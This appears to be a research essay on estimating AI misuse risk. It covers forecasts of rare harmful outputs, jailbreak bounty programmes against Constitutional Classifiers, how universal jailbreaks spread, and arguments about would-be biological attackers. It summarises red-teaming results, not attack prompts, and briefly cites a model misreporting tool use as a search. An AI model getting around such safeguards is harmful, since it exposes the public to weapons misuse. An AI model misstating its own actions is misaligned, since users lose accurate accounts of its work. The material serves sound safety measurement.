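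A developer still has good reasons to prefer the rate per harmful request. It can measure this rate before release, when a model has no users, accounts or actors. It can repeat the same test on every version and change the result quickly by retraining the model or adjusting a filter. It also doesn't have to guess how long attackers will persist. Multiplying the rate by the number of harmful requests gives the expected number of successes, if the test requests resemble the real ones.

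That condition is hard to meet, because one model can have very different rates for different kinds of request. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests in a test of its chat service, but refused only 84.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent.

A developer that already repeats its attacks can report several units without more testing. Shade's 8,000 attempts in the coding test give both the share of successful attempts and the number of broken scenarios, and the same data could also show the success rate after 10, 50 or 100 attempts. A developer that tries each harmful request only once would have to run more tests to learn those rates.

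## Anthropic's forecast of rare outputs from small tests

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions of messages a day after release. If one query in 100,000 reliably draws a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query, but a deployment with a million similar queries would include about ten. Even if all 1,000 test queries get safe answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three.

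*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, gets more information out of each test query by sampling its answer many times. A query's elicitation probability is the share of its sampled answers that show the unwanted behaviour, which is the per-attempt success probability *p* for that query. A query with an elicitation probability of 2% and one with a probability of one in a billion will both usually draw a refusal when tried once. But if several queries in a test reach 2%, this suggests that a larger set would contain some with higher probabilities.

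The forecasts from the jailbreak experiments covered more attempts at a fixed list of requests. Jones and colleagues instead forecast what happens as people send a growing number of different queries.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose a deployment consists of five queries with elicitation probabilities of 40%, 2%, 1%, 0.1% and zero. The worst-query risk is the highest of these, 40%. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 30%, it is 20%, because only one of the five queries is above the threshold.

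The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i* and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Here it is 1 − (0.6 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 1), or 42%.

The three measures can disagree badly, as they do for these two invented systems, which each receive 100,000 queries.

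| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | 0.005% for every query | 60% for one query, zero for the rest |
| Worst-query risk | 0.005% | 60% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 99.3% | 60% |

System A will almost certainly give someone a harmful answer, even though it has no dangerous query for a developer to find and block. Jones and colleagues likewise found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. In System B, blocking one query would remove all the risk. Until the developer blocks it, a person who knows that query will almost certainly get a harmful answer by repeating it up to ten times, compared with a 0.05% chance in ten tries on System A.

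### Extending a line from the ten worst queries

To forecast these measures, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a forecast made with scores can never turn into a probability above 100%.

They then rank the scores. The survival of a score is the share of queries that score higher, which in a test of 1,000 queries is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Through the ten highest scores they fit a straight line,

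log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *S* is the survival and *a* and *b* are constants. In a deployment with *n* queries, the worst one should have a survival of about 1/*n*. The line gives the score at that point, and *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability.

For example, suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability in a 1,000-query test is one in a million (10^−6), the highest is one in 10,000 (10^−4), and the points between them lie on a line. Every tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.67.

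| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The same line also gives the behaviour frequency. The line reaches 10% at 2.6 million queries, so about one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability of at least 10%. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for common queries and the line for rare ones. In the invented example, the average probability is about 1.33 in a million, which gives a 74% aggregate risk over a million queries. About nine-tenths of that average comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, most of which a test of this size would miss.

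### Why the line should be straight

The average of many independent measurements tends towards a bell curve, largely regardless of what is being measured. Extreme value theory has a similar result for maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of only three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a level *x* is

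1 − e^(−ε), with ε = e^(−(*x* − μ)/β),

where μ and β set the location and spread of the distribution. At high levels, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the survival is then −(*x* − μ)/β, which is a straight line in *x*. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know how ordinary queries behave, only how quickly queries thin out near the top.

The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink regularly as its training grows, and then check whether the forecasts work. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that many distributions have tails that bend, including the normal distribution, even though its maximum tends towards the Gumbel shape.

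The forecast also extrapolates a long way from only ten points. In the invented test, lowering the tenth-highest probability from one in a million to one in ten million would have raised the forecast for a billion queries from 45% to 73%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine topics involving biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the same piece of dangerous information. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the key word of the answer and gave the rest to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. They then used random subsets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

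The researchers compared the line, which uses only the top ten scores, with a log-normal fit, which puts a bell curve through all of them. They measured accuracy mainly by the log error, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and true values. A log error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and 1.3 means a factor of about 20.

| Measure | Mean log error, line | As a factor | Mean log error, log-normal | As a factor |
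|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 50 | 2.4 | 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 6 | 3.7 | 5,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 20 | 2.5 | 300 |

The log-normal fit did worst on behaviour frequency because a moderate underestimate of the highest scores leads to an enormous underestimate of how many queries pass a threshold. It also underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time. The line therefore tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

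If a forecast is off by a factor of 20, a predicted aggregate risk of 1% could mean a true risk of 20% or 0.05%. That accuracy is enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100 risk, but not a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the mean log error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests improved the forecasts, reducing the mean error by 0.68 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. When the line used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten.

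Many of the large relative errors were in estimates of very small probabilities. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence containing the dangerous fact. They could calculate this without sampling any answers, but the model could state the same fact in many other ways. In absolute terms, the mean errors for worst-query risk were all below two percentage points.

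A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere, though such an answer can be useless. The mean log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. However, the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries, and the researchers excluded substances for which harmful answers were already common in a preliminary test.

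Forecasts with errors this large can still help with comparisons. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one, based on which would find a more effective attack. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

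### How far the line can stretch

The deployments in the study were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require generating that many.

The size of the extrapolation depends on how many harmful queries about the same subject a service receives, since the test contains only those. If a service received 260,000 of them a day, as in the invented traffic at the start, it would receive 95 million in a year. Forecasting from a 1,000-query test would then mean extrapolating by a factor of about 95,000.

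The study also drew its test and deployment queries from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not change their queries when refused. All the models date from 2024. Newer models may have tails of a different shape, especially when separate filters screen their answers.

In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that is likely to make a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. In that case, the ten highest test scores would all come from other kinds of prompts. Even if the line through those scores were perfectly straight, the forecast could be far too low.

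They found such errors with real prompts too. Using messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, they measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast for only 2,050 prompts, based on 250 others, was too low by a factor of about 60.

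This contrasts with the overestimates that Jones and colleagues reported, and Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis can explain both. The usual way of assigning survival values places the top test scores slightly too close to the ordinary ones, which makes the line too steep on average and the forecast too high. Leaving a kind of query out of the test biases the forecast downward. A different formula for the survival values can correct the first bias, but no formula can recover information that the test queries don't contain.

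Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a median factor of 3.3. This training may help with known kinds of query, but attackers can still invent new ones.

### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Jones and colleagues relied on exact sentences because sampling takes a lot of compute. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, 500 sampled answers have a 95% chance of containing nothing harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by using importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

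Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the less safe version. If half the less safe version's answers are harmful, and the original is on average 5,000 times less likely to give them, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling would.

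They tried the method on five small downloadable models with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. To check it, they sampled 10,000 ordinary answers per request. The share of requests with at least one answer that the judge marked harmful ranged from 18% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. These shares may be too high, because even rare mistakes by the judge add up over 10,000 answers.

Small changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective wording. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, 5% drew a harmful answer from Phi-4 within 100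 attempts in their original wording, compared with 31% in the wording with the highest estimate. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what someone can elicit by rephrasing the request.

With many wordings, however, the estimates can predict the risk from new queries. If a share *F* of test queries has an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. Angell and colleagues estimated these shares from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and found that the predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so many of the new queries were probably paraphrases of the same requests as the test queries. Predicting responses to requests on new subjects would be harder.

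Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in place of the exact sentences in Jones and colleagues' method. A developer could do this with its own models, but an outside tester usually couldn't, because this form of importance sampling requires access to the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues also didn't test models that reason before answering, or conversations with more than one turn.

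Outsiders can instead approach a rare event in stages. Suppose 10% of prompts produce an answer above a certain length, 10% of similar prompts that pass this mark also pass a higher one, and 10% of those pass a third. The probability of passing all three is 0.1^3, or one in 1,000, but the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations. However, it generates artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

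The best estimator also depends on which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used very small models to compare methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A method that tended to overestimate could outperform the others when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, but it mostly did worse when the scoring penalised both errors about equally. For dangerous misuse, an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model without enough protection, while an overestimate may lead to unnecessary testing or restrictions.

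### OpenAI's forecasts before release

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts unwanted behaviour in the new answers. This sample is representative of the traffic it comes from, unlike OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, so its failure rate can serve directly as a forecast.

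The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real traffic. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of behaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying to users about the use of tools. Across several GPT-5 models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. This is far smaller than the errors in Jones and colleagues' main experiments, but the behaviours were common enough to appear in the sample, so OpenAI did not have to extrapolate.

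Some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently, and fewer to changes in what users asked.

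For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, and its average score was no better. It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error in 8 of them. Developers most need a forecast when rates change, but they can't know in advance which ones will.

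The method can't reliably measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At June 2025 traffic levels, a behaviour at that limit would have occurred about 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more of the conversations likely to cause failures, then correct the estimates for the overrepresentation. This is importance sampling again, applied to users' messages instead of the model's answers.

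The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want to hide misuse may be more likely to use temporary chats or withhold their data, so the forecast rates could underestimate deliberate misuse even if they are accurate for ordinary users.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run a rougher version of the test. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, so the dataset is probably an even poorer sample of people planning serious harm.

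## Universal jailbreaks: when many users' chances rise together

Jones and colleagues use an aggregate-risk formula that treats each query as succeeding or failing independently, but users can copy one another. If one user finds a jailbreak and posts it online, thousands of others may have a much better chance of success the next day, even though the model has not changed.

Sharing matters most for a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any harmful request in a field such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic's researchers look for these in particular. A person without scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. An attack that works only now and then would be of little use to this person, but a universal jailbreak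 works reliably and in effect removes the model's safeguards.

The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six out of ten questions. An attacker with an independent 60% chance on each question would get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time, whereas a universal jailbreak would supply nearly all of them. Because one person can share the jailbreak with others, different people's chances of success also rise together.

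### What the classifiers do

Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every word or part of a word, how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the classifier cuts the answer off.

Constitutional classifiers are named after their "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. A model without refusal training uses the list to write many harmless and harmful conversations, and the classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, the developers change the list and generate new examples.

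Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% against the same model with classifiers. The classifiers made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but the test left open whether a determined person could find one method that works every time, and Anthropic paid people to look for one.

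### The search for a universal jailbreak

For the first test, Anthropic ran a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an average answer from a model without safeguards. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many answers passed.

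None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is reasonable, because an attacker who lacks only one piece of information needs only that answer. But the partial successes were less useful than they may sound. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five questions.

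The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version with smaller classifiers and tested it on questions about chemical weapons. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

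In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, spending a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, and another had found one that Anthropic judged borderline.

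One universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats is a success rate of about 0.0003% per chat. Anyone who learned this method could have used it to get all eight answers from the same system, so the low rate is less reassuring than it would have been if each success had given one answer to one person.

The challenge favoured the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and closed the gaps those users found.

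### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first is their own version of the earlier pair of classifiers. The second uses an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. The third saves money by sending everything through a small classifier and passing only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The fourth, the production version, replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity that takes almost no extra computation.

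The testers again had eight questions. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five questions, got at least half the detail the unprotected model gave. A universal jailbreak is one that did so on all eight.

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Cost of the filters (first design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
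| Earlier pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear. The production version costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier and refuses one query in 2,000.

There is weaker evidence that the production version is also harder to break. At the first design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak is even less conclusive. They spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. If universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, there would be a 63% chance of finding none in that time. But Anthropic had by then raised its rewards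 for universal jailbreaks and given the testers sample questions, so the later designs faced a harder test.

The zeros in the table also cover only the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### The same average, a different risk

Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a system in a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

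Now suppose that nobody can succeed alone, but each year there is a 1% chance that someone publishes a method that gives everyone a 1% chance of success. Each person's overall chance is again 1 in 10,000 (1% of 1%), so the expected number of successes is still one. But nobody succeeds in 99 years out of 100, and about 100 people succeed in the remaining year.

Reality is probably a mixture. In the last column below, half of each person's risk is independent and half comes from a shared method.

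| | Independent | Shared method | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected successes per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1% | 1% |
| Successes in a year with a shared method | – | about 100 | about 50 |

Dependence between users' chances doesn't change the average number of successes, but it lowers the chance of at least one and makes very bad years far more likely. If a single success would be a catastrophe, an analyst who assumes independence would put the risk at 63% instead of 1%. But if hospitals and police could cope with one attack and not with a hundred, the same assumption would lead the analyst to miss nearly all of the danger.

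The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *P* be everyone's chance of success in a given year, which is the same for all *n* people but varies from year to year. The expected number of successes is *n* times the average of *P*. The chance of no successes is the average of (1 − *P*)^*n*, and because this expression curves upwards, its average over good and bad years is always at least as high as its value at the average *P*. (Differences between easy and hard requests lower the success rate of repeated attempts for the same mathematical reason.)

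Dependence also makes a record with no successes less informative. If the 10,000 people succeeded independently, the chance of ten years without a success would be about 0.005%, so one could conclude from such a record that the true rate was lower. With the shared method, that chance is 90%. Under the rule of three, ten years of attempts by 10,000 people would then count as ten trials instead of 100,000.

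### Outages, updates and leaks

Users also share the same model, filters and servers. An update may make the model more likely to answer a certain kind of harmful request from anyone. If a filter stops working for an afternoon, everyone who makes a harmful request then has a better chance of getting an answer. If the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leaked, they would be as hard to control as a model that anyone can download.

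Anthropic found a shared fault of this kind in its first bounty programme. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that the classifier had worked and a programming error was letting participants receive some text after it had been flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also found bugs that acted as jailbreaks, and they conclude that developers should treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

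### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers have long faced the same problem, which they call common-cause failure. A power station has more than one emergency generator so that it can survive losing one. But a flood, a faulty batch of parts or a maintenance mistake repeated on each machine can disable all of them.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose a station has two generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one emergency in 10,000, or 0.01%. If β is 10%, the chance of a common failure is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, and the chance that both fail separately is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, almost eleven times the independent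 figure. Adding a third generator would reduce the chance of losing them all only to about 0.1%, because the common cause would disable that one too.

Dependence between the generators raises the risk, whereas in the example with 10,000 people it lowered the chance of at least one success. The station loses its emergency power only if every generator fails, and shared causes make that more likely. With many would-be attackers, one success is enough to cause harm, and shared causes concentrate the successes in fewer years, so more years pass without any.

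Both effects apply to AI misuse. Layers of filters resemble the generators because a harmful answer gets through only if every layer misses it. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful answers would together miss one in 10,000 if they were independent, but about one in 900 with a β of 10%. Developers therefore gain more from a second filter that makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers.

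A universal jailbreak gets past all the layers of defense for everyone who has it, so it is a common cause of failure across both layers and users.

### One repair protects everyone

A shared weakness also helps the defender, because a single repair can stop everyone who uses it. If 100 people instead succeeded in 100 unrelated ways, the provider would have to find and fix 100 problems. In its documents on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes reproducing jailbreaks as people report them, fixing the gaps and testing again.

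How quickly the provider closes the gap matters a great deal. The shared-method example assumed that the method worked all year. Suppose instead that the provider closes the gap partway through, and that attempts and successes are spread evenly over the year.

| Time until the repair | Expected successes in a year with a shared method | Chance of at least one success in any year |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100 | 1% |
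| 30 days | 8 | 1% |
| 7 days | 1.9 | 0.85% |
| 1 day | 0.3 | 0.24% |

Fixing a universal jailbreak within a month prevents more than 90% of the harm on average, but hardly changes the chance that someone succeeds. To lower that chance substantially, the provider has to act within days or make the jailbreak harder to find.

The table assumes that everyone learns the method at once. More often, it would spread from person to person. If one person has it at first and the number doubles every three days, 32 people have it after 15 days and 1,024 after 30. Halving the response time then cuts the number of people who ever had a working method by 97%. (A safety case discussed later simulates the effect of a jailbreak's release on the risk over a year.)

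A universal jailbreak posted on a large forum reaches more would-be attackers, but the provider can read the forum too. A small group that keeps its method secret gives the provider less evidence and may be able to use the method for longer. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may therefore be more dangerous if they share it only with a small group, even though far fewer people benefit.

A change that blocks one version of an attack may miss a close variation. A new model can also bring back a weakness that developers had fixed in its predecessor, so OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

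### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading AI systems before and after release, often with the developers. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time it needed had increased, at least for biological misuse, the best-defended subject. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

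The fortyfold increase partly reflects whether a method was already public. The expert broke the first model in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new method for the second, which took seven hours. Once someone shares a new method, others may need only a few minutes to use it.

Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AI Security Institute researcher, reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories on the same system. Davies attributes the difference to companies investing in protection against a narrow set of dangers. The institute reports much less progress for downloadable models. Users can remove the refusal training with few resources and switch off any extra filters.

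In a 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that these included longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so it offers less assurance than if the same experts had tried and failed to get around it.

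These times are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the institute's seven hours are the working time of an expert who succeeded, while the 3,700 hours of the public challenge include the time of everyone who failed. In the bounty programme, the people who found the four universal jailbreaks in Cunningham and colleagues' first design reported spending 27 hours each on average, and the one who broke the exchange classifier spent 100. The working time of successful attackers indicates how much effort one skilled person needs. Estimating how soon somebody will find a universal jailbreak also requires knowing how many people are looking and how skilled they are.

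Hours of human effort may become a poorer measure of how hard universal jailbreaks are to find as computers take over the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI ran its own automated search for GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on a single standard AI chip.

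Attacks can also be measured in money, which can cover the work of both people and machines. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000.

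A price of $14,000 would deter most individuals, but the first buyer can share the result. The price comes to $14 each if 1,000 people split it. An attacker who doesn't care which model gives the answer can also choose the cheapest one to break.

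## Biological attacks: how many people would try, and who among them matters

A thousand people could share a jailbreak that gets full answers about biological weapons, but an attack would follow only if at least one of them wanted to carry it out and could do everything else it requires. The best arguments that a service with hundreds of millions of users must include such a person are about biotechnology in general rather than chatbots.

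### Many people with the means

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, suggests that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations because someone soon ends a civilisation once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to do so.

His model has two quantities. *E* is the number of people or groups who have the means to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and all have the same *P*, the chance that civilisation survives *y* years is

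(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

This is the formula for a run of failed attempts, with years of opportunity in place of attempts. To find the median survival time, set the expression equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

*y* = ln 0.5 / (*E* × ln(1 − *P*)).

For small *P*, ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly −*P*, and ln 0.5 is −0.69, so

median survival ≈ 0.69 / (*E* × *P*).

In one of Sotos's examples, a million people are capable of ending civilization, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so. *E* × *P* is then 0.001, which gives a median of about 690 years until civilization ends and a 1% chance that it ends within ten. If the number of capable people grew by 2% a year, the median would fall to about 135 years.

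*E* could conceivably reach a million in the future. Sotos counted about 1.56 million names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more articles. But *E* includes only people who can both make or obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. By that definition, Sotos estimated that *E* was about two at the time, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

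He also writes that survival would be shorter if *P* varied around the same average. This is true if *P* differs from person to person, although the effect is tiny as long as everyone's chance is small. If everyone shares the same *P* but its value is uncertain, survival would be longer, for the same reason that a shared jailbreak makes years without any success more likely.

### The apocalyptic residual

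Bostrom makes a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), based on how much people vary. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual". A randomly chosen person has a small chance of belonging to this group, whether through ideological hatred, a wish for revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. For almost any action, however destructive, a large enough population will therefore include someone who chooses it.

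When each attack can do more damage, fewer capable people are enough to make the world unsafe. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person there could destroy civilisation, but he thinks hundreds of people would each destroy a city. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive. But if the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions, he expects civilisation would probably end within a few years.

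He considers it an open question whether such a technology exists. In a reply, Ćirković proposes using deradicalisation to shrink the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom writes that his conclusion "almost follows from the law of large numbers". This law implies that the share of dangerous people in a large population will be close to the chance that a random person is dangerous, but that chance has to be estimated separately. As Bostrom acknowledges, there must also be overlap between the people who would attack and the people who could. The overlap is easy to see in his example of an imaginary bomb because everyone is able to build one.

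### Four traits in one person

Against this, one can argue that a biological attack requires intent, skill, resources and persistence, which rarely meet in one person. The expected number of people with all four is

users × Pr(intent) × Pr(skill, given intent) × Pr(resources, given intent and skill) × Pr(persistence, given the other three).

With invented shares, a service with 100 million users might have the following funnel.

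| Stage | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| All users | – | 100 million |
| Would want to kill large numbers of people | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
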